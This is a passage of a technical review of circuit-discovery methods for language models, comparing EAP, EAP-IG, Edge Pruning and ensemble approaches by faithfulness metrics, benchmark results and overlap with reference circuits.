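| Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness, signed selection | Faithfulness, absolute selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
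| 2 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Signed selection gives higher average faithfulness, which CPR measures, while absolute selection keeps faithfulness closer to 1, which CMD measures. Mueller and colleagues introduced the two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help a model perform a task and for finding every component that affects its performance. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

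A method's CPR and CMD can describe different circuits. For EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, Arad and colleagues list a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. One series of circuits could not have both scores, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 means an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20.

### Better selection from the same scores

Two teams in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task tried to improve on circuits from EAP-IG. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the selection in three ways.

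The first change filters out edges with unstable scores. An edge can support the behaviour on some prompts and oppose it on others. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges changed sign on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did on the multiple-choice colour questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open language model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore bootstrap the scores. They draw ten new datasets from the training prompts with replacement, score the edges on each, and compute a 95% confidence interval for each edge's mean score. They keep an edge only if its interval lies entirely beyond a threshold on one side.

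This filter is less strict than one based on a correct 95% interval. The interval is calculated using the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by √10. But the standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty in a score, so the interval is about three times too narrow. Drawing more bootstrap samples from the same data would keep shrinking it.

The second change addresses a weakness of absolute selection. In the three-head example, absolute selection adds the opposing head too early, and faithfulness drops to 0.33. Nikankin and colleagues reserve a fixed share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by absolute score. The best share varies, so they tune it for each model and task.

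The third change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming, a technique for optimising a sum of yes-or-no choices under constraints. The program maximises the total score of the selected edges within the budget. It also requires every node between the embeddings and the logits to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, so no edges need to be pruned afterwards.

Nikankin and colleagues report that the program achieved much higher total scores than greedy search but hardly improved faithfulness. They suggest that the edge scores are too inaccurate for better optimisation to help. The same thing happens in the six-edge example, where the scores are exact, which suggests another reason. With three edges allowed, the route from the embeddings through B and A to the logits has the highest total score, 1.06. It carries only the 0.18 that passes from B to A, so its faithfulness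 is 0.24. Greedy search's two-edge route has a total score of only 0.78 but a faithfulness of 0.40. Adding up edge scores counts the same effect at every edge along a route, which favours long routes even when the scores are exact.

For CMD on the public test set, Nikankin and colleagues chose the program with a reserved share, and for CPR they chose the program with bootstrapping. Each combination beat greedy EAP-IG in four of the six model-task pairs. On average across all six, CMD worsened slightly, from 0.075 to 0.077, and CPR improved from 2.54 to 2.56.

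Bootstrapping probably accounts for most of the improvement in CPR. On the validation data, bootstrapping alone raised CPR in all six pairings, while the program alone raised it in only two. But bootstrapping can make CMD much worse. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. This may be because the filter removes weak edges that large circuits need to match the full model.

### Combining several scorers

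*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from several methods. Its parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one interpolating inputs and the other activations. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum or minimum. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. The hybrid ensemble averages the three sets of scores from the parallel ensemble with those from the sequential one.

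Edge Pruning gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, which does not show whether the edge supports or opposes the behaviour. Mondorf and colleagues recover the sign either from the original EAP-IG score or from the gradient of the metric with respect to the edge's value.

The table compares both teams' methods with input-interpolating EAP-IG on the competition's private test set. It covers the three pairings that both teams entered. "Colours" refers to the multiple-choice questions.

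| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, colours | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Nikankin and colleagues, all three changes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
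| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The hybrid ensemble raises average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, mostly because of IOI in GPT-2 small, but average CMD stays at 0.03. Its circuits therefore perform the task more strongly but don't describe the full model any better. Mondorf and colleagues tuned the Edge Pruning stage to minimise CMD minus CPR, and CPR varies far more than CMD, so the tuning mostly optimised for CPR. The parallel ensemble has the same average CPR as EAP-IG because gains on IOI cancel a loss on the colour questions. That loss is uncertain because the private test set has only 50 colour questions.

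On these three pairings, changing the selection did not improve on EAP-IG. The change looks better in the competition report by Arad and colleagues because the report's EAP-IG scores for these pairings match the public-test scores that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original benchmark, not the private-test scores that Mondorf and colleagues list. On GPT-2 small, for instance, the report lists a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG, while Mondorf and colleagues list 1.89 for the private set.

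Differences between implementations can also be larger than a method's gain over its baseline. Nikankin and colleagues report a public-test CPR of 2.49 for greedy EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 in the original benchmark, but they improved on their own baseline by only 0.02. Mondorf and colleagues also could not reproduce the original baselines exactly.

A third team scored complete routes from the embeddings to the logits instead of single edges, which in principle avoids counting one effect several times. Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.02 for this method on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not much better than the 0.72 for random scores. They conclude that no method clearly won, though the competition did not compare running times.

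### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learns a mask over all the edges at once. The faithfulness test either keeps or corrupts each edge, whereas Edge Pruning blends the edge's clean and corrupted values using a number w_e between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (kept). Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the values w_e to minimise the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, while a penalty pushes the mask towards a target number of edges. With edge masks alone, training had trouble reaching very small circuits, so a second mask over the nodes lets it remove all of a node's outgoing edges together. After training, Edge Pruning rounds each value to 0 or 1. Like the feature masks in the previous section, the result can reflect interactions between edges.

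Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, using GPT-2 small circuits that kept about 3.4% of the model's edges. With 200 training examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning's circuits, 0.92 for ACDC's and 3.47 for EAP's. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC over five hours and EAP 21 seconds.

With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was faster than EAP (51 minutes against 3.4 hours) because it used a fixed number of training steps regardless of dataset size. This is not a practical advantage, since EAP's circuits were no better with 100,000 examples than with 200, and a researcher could use the smaller set.

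The comparison does not include EAP-IG, so it does not show how a learned mask compares with path averaging. Mueller and colleagues tested another mask-learning method, uniform gradient sampling, against EAP-IG. It matched EAP-IG's CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but did worse on IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.03 against 0.02) and on the colour questions (0.20 against 0.08). Considering edges jointly therefore does not guarantee a better circuit.

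Learning a mask does not identify a unique circuit either. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits had similar sizes and KL divergences, but the intersection over union of their edges ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Different sets of edges can therefore reproduce the model's output about equally well, perhaps because some components are redundant.

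### Shortlisting edges before learning a mask

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP first to reduce the computation Edge Pruning needs. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. Their method, HAP, discards the edges with the lowest absolute EAP scores and trains a mask on the rest, using the scores to set the mask's starting values. The table shows their results on IOI in GPT-2 small, for circuits containing about 6% of the edges.

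| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| HAP | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

HAP takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast, though Gu and colleagues describe it as 46% faster. Its circuits are about as faithful as Edge Pruning's but slightly less accurate. HAP still takes roughly 400 times as long as EAP alone.

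HAP also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop the model from naming the person who performs the action. These heads matter for IOI, but EAP gives them low scores and misses some of them when it selects a small circuit directly. HAP uses a loose threshold for the shortlist, so these heads stay on it until training can reveal their importance.

The evidence comes from one task and one small model, and Gu and colleagues did not optimise the threshold. They also did not separate the benefit of fewer edges from that of better starting values. Better starting values alone may speed up training, even when no edges are discarded, as in the sequential ensemble.

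Making the shortlist with EAP-IG instead of EAP could reduce the risk of discarding saturated components. This would add little to the total time, since training takes almost all of HAP's 26 minutes. Gu and colleagues did not test this combination.

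## How much faithfulness the averaging gains

Replacing EAP scores with EAP-IG scores while keeping the selection rule fixed makes circuits much more faithful on some tasks and no more faithful on others.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues ran the first comparison, on six tasks. For each task, they scored the edges of GPT-2 small with EAP, five-point EAP-IG and exact activation patching, then used greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges. If no circuit for a task was faithful at 1,000 edges, they extended the search to 2,000. These sizes range from about 0.1% to 6% of the model's edges.

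Comparing EAP's circuits with the patching circuits shows why EAP's are unfaithful. If the patching circuits are more faithful, the cause is EAP's inaccurate estimates. If they are also unfaithful, the cause is either scoring edges one at a time or the search.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | EAP-IG compared with patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | no gain; both level off near 0.6 | much worse; patching soon passes 0.8 |
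| Gender-Bias | no gain; both pass 0.8 | worse, but only up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | about 0.1 higher for small circuits | no clear advantage for patching |
| Capital–Country | at least 0.2 higher at every size | no clear advantage for patching |
| SVA | much higher; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | both good at 250 edges |
| Hypernymy | much higher, and the gap grows with size | patching falls short of EAP-IG with KL divergence |

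Some of these results look different when expressed as logit differences. On IOI, a faithfulness of 0.6 means a logit difference of about 2.3, compared with 3.8 for the full model. The odds in favour of the right name are then roughly 10 to 1 for the circuits and 45 to 1 for the full model, so the circuits do the task but with a weaker preference. The gain of 0.2 on Capital–Country equals 2.6 logits, which multiplies the odds of the right country by about 13.

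A Gender-Bias circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 has lost almost all of the bias it is supposed to explain, which makes the tie on that task less reassuring.

IOI is the clearest case where approximation error lowers faithfulness and averaging doesn't fix it. Exact patching scores raise faithfulness by at least 0.2 over EAP, and EAP-IG recovers none of that gain. However, patching has this advantage on IOI only with the logit difference, not with KL divergence.

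### KL divergence and larger models

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so it reflects changes in the probabilities of words that the task metric ignores. On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit at that size was about halfway to full faithfulness.

For a later experiment, Hanna and colleagues needed the smallest circuit for each task that was at least 85% faithful. These circuits all came from activation patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence. For three other tasks (completing price ranges, continuing number sequences and naming a country's capital), they used circuits from the KL version of EAP-IG with 200 to 300 edges, less than 1% of the graph.

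KL divergence is therefore a good choice when patching takes too much compute. But the finding that EAP-IG always matches or beats EAP applies to the version that uses the task metric. A researcher can run both versions and keep the more faithful circuit, because scoring takes little compute compared with evaluation.

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, too, EAP-IG did better than EAP wherever Hanna and colleagues could see a difference between the methods. Hypernymy remained the hardest task. EAP's complete failure on SVA did not recur, but the researchers did not test very small circuits, where such a failure would be most likely. (Their appendix attributes the failure to EAP-IG, but their main results show that it was EAP's.) Without circuits found by patching for comparison, these experiments also can't show how much approximation error still reduces faithfulness in larger models.

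### Agreement with exact patching scores

The standard explanation for these gains is saturation. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, describes EAP-IG as a correction for edges where the loss is flat around the clean input. If this were the whole explanation, EAP-IG's scores would be closer to the true patching effects than EAP's. Hanna and colleagues tested this in four ways and got mixed results.

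- **Size of the error.** EAP-IG's average error was generally slightly smaller than EAP's, but the difference between them was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
- **Pearson correlation.** EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower.
- **Kendall correlation.** When they ranked all the edges by absolute score, EAP's ranking agreed significantly better with patching than EAP-IG's did.
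- **Shared top edges.** They also took the n highest-ranked edges from each method and from patching, and measured the proportion in common for n up to 400. EAP-IG generally shared more edges with patching only when n was below about 50.

These results are compatible because each measure gives weight to different edges. The invented scores below show how one method can have a much higher Pearson correlation than another, but a much lower Kendall correlation and about the same total error.

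| Edge | Exact effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

EAP is exact for every edge except A, which is saturated. EAP-IG underestimates both strong edges and puts the four weak ones in reverse order. The total error is 0.90 for EAP and 0.88 for EAP-IG. The Pearson correlation with the exact effects is 0.43 for EAP and 0.99 for EAP-IG, because the strong edges dominate it and a uniform underestimate doesn't affect it. Kendall's τ is 0.87 for EAP and 0.20 for EAP-IG, because it counts every pair of edges equally. But only EAP-IG ranks the most important edge first.

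The weak edges dominate Kendall's τ even more in a real model. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, and only 0.3% of these include one of the 50 most important edges. A method could therefore rank these 50 edges badly and still have a high τ, which makes τ close to irrelevant for choosing a small circuit.

The formulas suggest why EAP might rank the weak edges better. Like patching, EAP keeps everything else at its clean value when it takes its gradient, and a first-order estimate is nearly exact for small changes. EAP-IG's joint path adds interactions that patching does not measure. When an edge makes a large change, avoiding saturation can remove more error than these interactions add, but the thousands of edges that barely change anything have little saturation to correct.

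Earlier work had already shown that accurate estimates are not essential. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered reference circuits better than ACDC, which patches edges exactly, and concluded that EAP's advantage did not come from very accurate approximation. Large EAP scores were still informative, since on IOI only six edges with absolute scores above 0.25 lay outside the circuit found by hand.

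### Whether a few edges decide the result

Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits because it scores the most critical edges correctly, even though its overall ranking is no better. The best evidence for this explanation comes from SVA, where EAP alone underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. They describe that edge as essential for high faithfulness.

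A single missing edge can do this much damage because later components depend on the information it carries. Suppose the clean prompt is about "keys" and the circuit leaves out that edge. The first MLP then receives the embedding of "key", and every component that reads the MLP's output receives information about a singular noun. Adding edges further along the same route cannot correct this. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges, which is consistent with a missing edge of this kind.

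A single gradient is also likely to misjudge this edge, because patching it makes a large change, swapping one word's whole embedding for another's, and almost the entire network lies downstream. Marks and colleagues found the same weakness in Pythia-70M, where the first-order score underestimated features in the first layer's MLP.

The greedy search can make such errors worse, because underrating one important edge near the logits can stop the search from reaching a whole branch of the network.

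The explanation is less convincing for the other tasks. EAP-IG's advantage in shared edges is limited to the top 50 or so, which could matter a lot in a circuit of 100 edges. A circuit of 1,000 edges has room for all 50, so EAP can miss one of them only by ranking it very low or by never reaching it in the search. This may have happened on Capital–Country, where the gap persists at every size. On Hypernymy, EAP's circuit reaches about half of full faithfulness, so it contains some working routes, but the gap keeps growing as the circuits get larger. It seems more likely there that EAP misses many moderately important edges than a single essential one.

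On IOI too, EAP-IG's scores correlate better with exact patching than EAP's do, but its circuits are no more faithful. Better agreement on the strong edges evidently doesn't guarantee a more faithful circuit.

It would be easy to test directly whether the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP explains the gap on SVA by itself. A researcher could add the edge to EAP's circuits, remove it from EAP-IG's, and measure faithfulness again. If the edge explains the gap, the two methods' scores should roughly swap. Hanna and colleagues do not report such a test, so the evidence that a few edges decide faithfulness remains circumstantial even for SVA.

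### Results on the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark extends the comparison to newer models and harder tasks. It includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. The table gives the scores listed by Arad and colleagues for three methods. "Inputs" and "activations" are versions of EAP-IG that interpolate the input embeddings or the activations. CPR averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD averages the distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better.

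| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: activations | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
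| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
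| Average | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Interpolating inputs beats EAP on CPR in all eleven combinations. Its only loss is to the version that interpolates activations, on the easy ARC questions in Gemma-2 2B, and the two tie on IOI in Qwen-2.5. Interpolating activations is less reliable, since it beats EAP in seven combinations but loses to it on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 and on the colour questions and both ARC sets in Llama-3.1.

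Interpolating inputs has almost no overall advantage over EAP on CMD. It does better in four combinations, ties in four and does worse in three. The losses are on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and on the harder ARC set in Llama-3.1. The test set has only 50 colour questions, so the 0.01 loss in Qwen-2.5 is too small to be meaningful, and even the 0.05 loss in Llama-3.1 is uncertain. The ARC loss of 0.04 was measured on a larger set of 586 questions.

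Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from circuits that perform the task more strongly, often more strongly than the model itself. This is a real improvement for finding which components support a behaviour. But IOI in Qwen-2.5 is the only combination of task and model where averaging makes a large difference to how closely the circuit matches the model's behaviour.

The near-tie on CMD is compatible with the gains in GPT-2 small, because small circuits barely affect CMD. If averaging brought faithfulness 0.2 closer to 1 for every circuit with up to 2% of the edges, CMD would fall by 0.004, too little to show at two decimal places.

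On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP has an unusual combination of a mediocre CMD (0.15) and a low CPR (0.26). A method would get about that CPR if its circuits recovered nothing until they included half the edges. One explanation is that EAP finds many of the important edges but gives some of them the wrong sign, so the signed ranking used for CPR puts them last. A single gradient can get the sign wrong when the slope at the clean input differs from the slope further along the path, and averaging gradients along the path can correct this.

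Averaging also helps when scoring whole nodes. Arad and colleagues report that node attribution patching has a higher CPR with integrated gradients in eight of the eleven combinations and the same CPR in two. In the remaining one, IOI in Qwen-2.5, the CPR is 0.01 lower.

The choice of replacement values affects CMD more than averaging gradients does. EAP's mean CMD over the eleven combinations is 0.08 in the table, where it uses activations from the corrupted prompt, and 0.19 when it uses average activations instead. This is probably partly because the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, so scores based on those activations measure the same change that the test makes. A study that still uses average activations should switch to corrupted-prompt activations before adding interpolation points.

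### Circuits that beat exact patching

EAP-IG with KL divergence found a more faithful Hypernymy circuit than exact patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that exact patching does not always produce the best circuit, because the method still scores each edge separately.

The benchmark has similar cases. Arad and colleagues give CPR scores for exact edge patching in three combinations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 |
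|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Exact patching finds the most faithful circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small, as it did in the earlier experiments, but EAP-IG does best in both Qwen-2.5 comparisons. On the colour questions, exact patching does no better than EAP, so approximation error does not appear to limit EAP's faithfulness there.

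EAP-IG can do better partly because it takes gradients under conditions closer to those of the faithfulness test, which corrupts 98% of the edges when the circuit contains 2%. An edge that is redundant in a clean network may be essential when most other edges are corrupted, and gradients along the joint path can reflect its importance. This would also explain why EAP-IG can find a better circuit without approximating patching effects much better than EAP does.

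Hanna and colleagues raise the less favourable possibility that the Hypernymy circuit performs well because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. If the logit difference starts at zero and three heads independently change it by 3, 2 and −2, a circuit with only the first head has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it omits two heads with large effects.

It is not obvious why EAP-IG would leave such heads out. The search selects edges by absolute score, and the formula has no built-in bias against opposing edges. If the logits respond linearly to an edge, the KL version gives equal absolute scores to opposing and supporting edges that change the logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. Any bias would have to come from the network's non-linear parts or from which nodes the search reaches.

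The existing data could settle the question for Hypernymy. Hanna and colleagues had computed exact patching scores for every edge, so they could count how many of the strongest opposing edges each circuit contains. If the EAP-IG circuit contains about as many as the patching circuit, its higher faithfulness is a real improvement. If it contains far fewer, the patching circuit may describe the model better despite its lower faithfulness.

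## Why a circuit can match a reference and still be unfaithful

Researchers often judge a circuit by its overlap with a reference, usually a circuit that people found by hand. Overlap counts every edge equally, but faithfulness depends on whether the edges carry information all the way from the embeddings to the logits. A circuit can therefore contain almost the whole reference and still fail the task.

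### Precision, recall and intersection over union

Let F be the set of edges in the circuit that a method finds and R the set of edges in the reference. The usual measures of overlap are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F \cup R|}.$$

Precision is the share of edges in the found circuit that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of reference edges that the method found. Intersection over union (IoU, also called Jaccard similarity) falls when the found circuit includes edges outside the reference or misses edges in it. The same formulas apply to nodes.

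In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced IOI in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which form the best-known reference circuit. One of ACDC's circuits for the task contains nine of these heads and no others, so its node precision is 100%, but its recall and IoU are both 35%. Similarly, all 68 edges that ACDC found for Greater-Than are in that task's 262-edge reference, but their recall is 26%.

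When a method ranks edges, its precision and recall depend on the circuit size. Conmy and colleagues therefore plotted recall against the false-positive rate, the share of non-reference edges that the method selects. The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. ACDC's AUC was 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on Greater-Than, higher than those of the two older methods compared. Syed and colleagues used the same test to argue for EAP, which had the highest AUC on two of three tasks. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) later compared methods by AUC against manual circuits, and Bhaskar and colleagues reported such curves alongside faithfulness.

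A low false-positive rate is easy to achieve in a graph with so many irrelevant edges. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI reference has 1,041 edges. If a method selects 2,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and 1,000 of them are in the reference, its recall is 96% and its false-positive rate is only 3%, even though half of the edges it selected are not in the reference.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG matched the reference circuits at least as well as EAP did, with better precision and recall for both nodes and edges on Greater-Than, and similar edge precision and recall on IOI. The faithfulness results agree: EAP-IG was slightly more faithful than EAP on Greater-Than and equally faithful on IOI. Overlap can therefore rank two methods correctly without showing whether either method's circuits are faithful.

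### How one missing edge breaks a circuit

In an invented example, the reference has ten edges, and all information passes from the embeddings to the first MLP (MLP 0) and then through four heads. The network is linear, and an edge's effect is the share of the clean–corrupted difference that disappears when a researcher patches only that edge.

| Edges | Effects |
|---|---|
| embeddings → MLP 0 | 1.0 |
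| MLP 0 → A, B, C, D | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| A → D | 0.1 |
| A, B, C, D → logits | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |

The next table compares three circuits that a method might find.

| Found circuit | Precision | Recall | IoU | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all edges except A → D | 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| all edges except embeddings → MLP 0 | 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| only embeddings → MLP 0 → A → logits | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

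Without the edge from the embeddings, MLP 0 receives only corrupted input, so the other nine edges have no clean signal to transmit, even though they are all correct. The three-edge circuit works better, although it has only a third as much overlap with the reference.

The problem does not show up in node overlap, because the nine-edge circuit contains every head and MLP in the reference (all four heads and MLP 0).

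Pruning nodes that have no input before measuring overlap would expose this failure, because it would delete all nine edges. Pruning would not help if MLP 0 kept some other, unimportant input. The nine edges would then survive and overlap would stay high, but faithfulness would still be close to zero.

### Cases in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit. This circuit has a faithfulness of 0%. Its logit difference is 0.03, so it gives the right name almost the same logit as the wrong one. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than has a faithfulness of 51% and gives valid years about 0.19 more probability than invalid ones, compared with 0.81 for the full model.

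The Greater-Than result is better evidence than the IOI result, though the IOI result is more dramatic. The manual IOI circuit covers only attention heads, and Hanna and colleagues leave MLPs out when they measure precision and recall on this task. If they also left MLPs out when measuring overlap, a circuit could reach 90% overlap without including any MLP, and it might have been unfaithful for that reason. The manual Greater-Than circuit includes MLPs, so this explanation does not apply to the Greater-Than result.

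For subject–verb agreement, the reference is the circuit that greedy search builds from exact patching scores, so it does not depend on human judgement. From about 250 edges upward, EAP's circuit shares more nodes and more edges with this reference than EAP-IG's does. But at about 250 edges, the reference and EAP-IG's circuit are both highly faithful, while EAP's is not.

Hanna and colleagues again suspect that EAP's circuit is unfaithful because it lacks the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. In a circuit of 250 edges, leaving out one edge lowers recall by only 0.4 percentage points. EAP can easily make up for this by matching a few more unimportant edges, because the overlap measure counts all edges equally.

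Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the right nodes are not enough. They tested ACDC circuits with only the edges ACDC had selected, and with every edge leaving the source nodes of those edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, even though the source nodes were the same.

### Overlap between tasks

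Researchers also use the overlap between two tasks' circuits to judge whether a model solves both tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested this use of overlap by running each task's circuit on the other tasks. If two tasks share a mechanism, each task's circuit should be faithful on the other task.

They used the circuits from the previous section that had at least 85% faithfulness. Their six original tasks might not have shared any mechanisms, so they added Country–Capital, the reverse of Capital–Country, and the price and sequence variants of Greater-Than. They divided each cross-task score by the faithfulness of the test task's own circuit.

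Every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least about 0.25, but edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15. The Greater-Than variants had a node IoU of 0.6 or more with one another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, reports a similar gap in Gemma-3-12B. It concludes that different tasks reuse the same components but connect them through partly different edges.

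Some of this gap comes from chance overlap, because GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes, including the embeddings and logits. Two circuits of 63 randomly chosen nodes each would share about 25 nodes, giving an IoU of 0.25. Two circuits of 250 randomly chosen edges each would share about two edges, giving an IoU of 0.004. An edge IoU of 0.1 is therefore far above chance, but two circuits with a statistically significant overlap can still differ in most of their edges.

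Across the task pairs, cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly with both node IoU (0.86) and edge IoU (0.83). A linear regression on node IoU explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and adding edge IoU did not improve the regression.

These figures overstate how useful overlap is. Most pairs have little overlap and almost no transfer, while the pairs that Hanna and colleagues added as likely matches have a lot of both. The correlation could therefore be strong even if overlap only distinguished unrelated tasks from near-copies. Overlap is least informative between these extremes, where researchers would most want to use it.

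The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital–Country have a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit scores only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a similar node IoU, 0.64, but transfer well in both directions.

IoU has the same value whichever circuit comes first, so it cannot account for the difference between 0.61 and 0.2. Any prediction based on it must miss one of the two scores by at least 0.2. Transfer depends on direction because circuits differ in size. Suppose a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, so that their IoU is 0.25. The larger circuit contains everything that the smaller one's task needs, but the smaller one lacks 300 edges that the other task may need. The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, which probably explains why it transfers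 better.

The difference in performance is smaller than it looks from the two scores. Based on the baselines in the first section, a circuit with no preference between the right and wrong answers would score 0.52 on Capital–Country and 0.25 on Hypernymy. The Hypernymy circuit's 0.61 on Capital–Country corresponds to a logit difference of at most about 1.1, compared with 6.1 for the full model. The Capital–Country circuit's 0.2 on Hypernymy corresponds to a very slight preference for the wrong category. Neither circuit does the other's task well, so this pair is a weak example of one-way transfer, although the argument about symmetry still holds.

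Recall does depend on direction, so Hanna and colleagues tested it too. For each pair of tasks, they measured how much of one task's circuit the other's contained. Recall reproduced the similarity among the Greater-Than tasks and the wide coverage of the Hypernymy circuit, but it overestimated the similarity of several pairs, including Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks. A large circuit contains many edges of any other circuit, and recall still counts every edge equally. In the ten-edge example, the circuit with no faithfulness has a recall of 90%.

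### Omissions that faithfulness misses

A faithful circuit can be incomplete, and overlap can reveal this. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a manual circuit might measure completeness better than it measures faithfulness, provided the manual circuit is itself complete.

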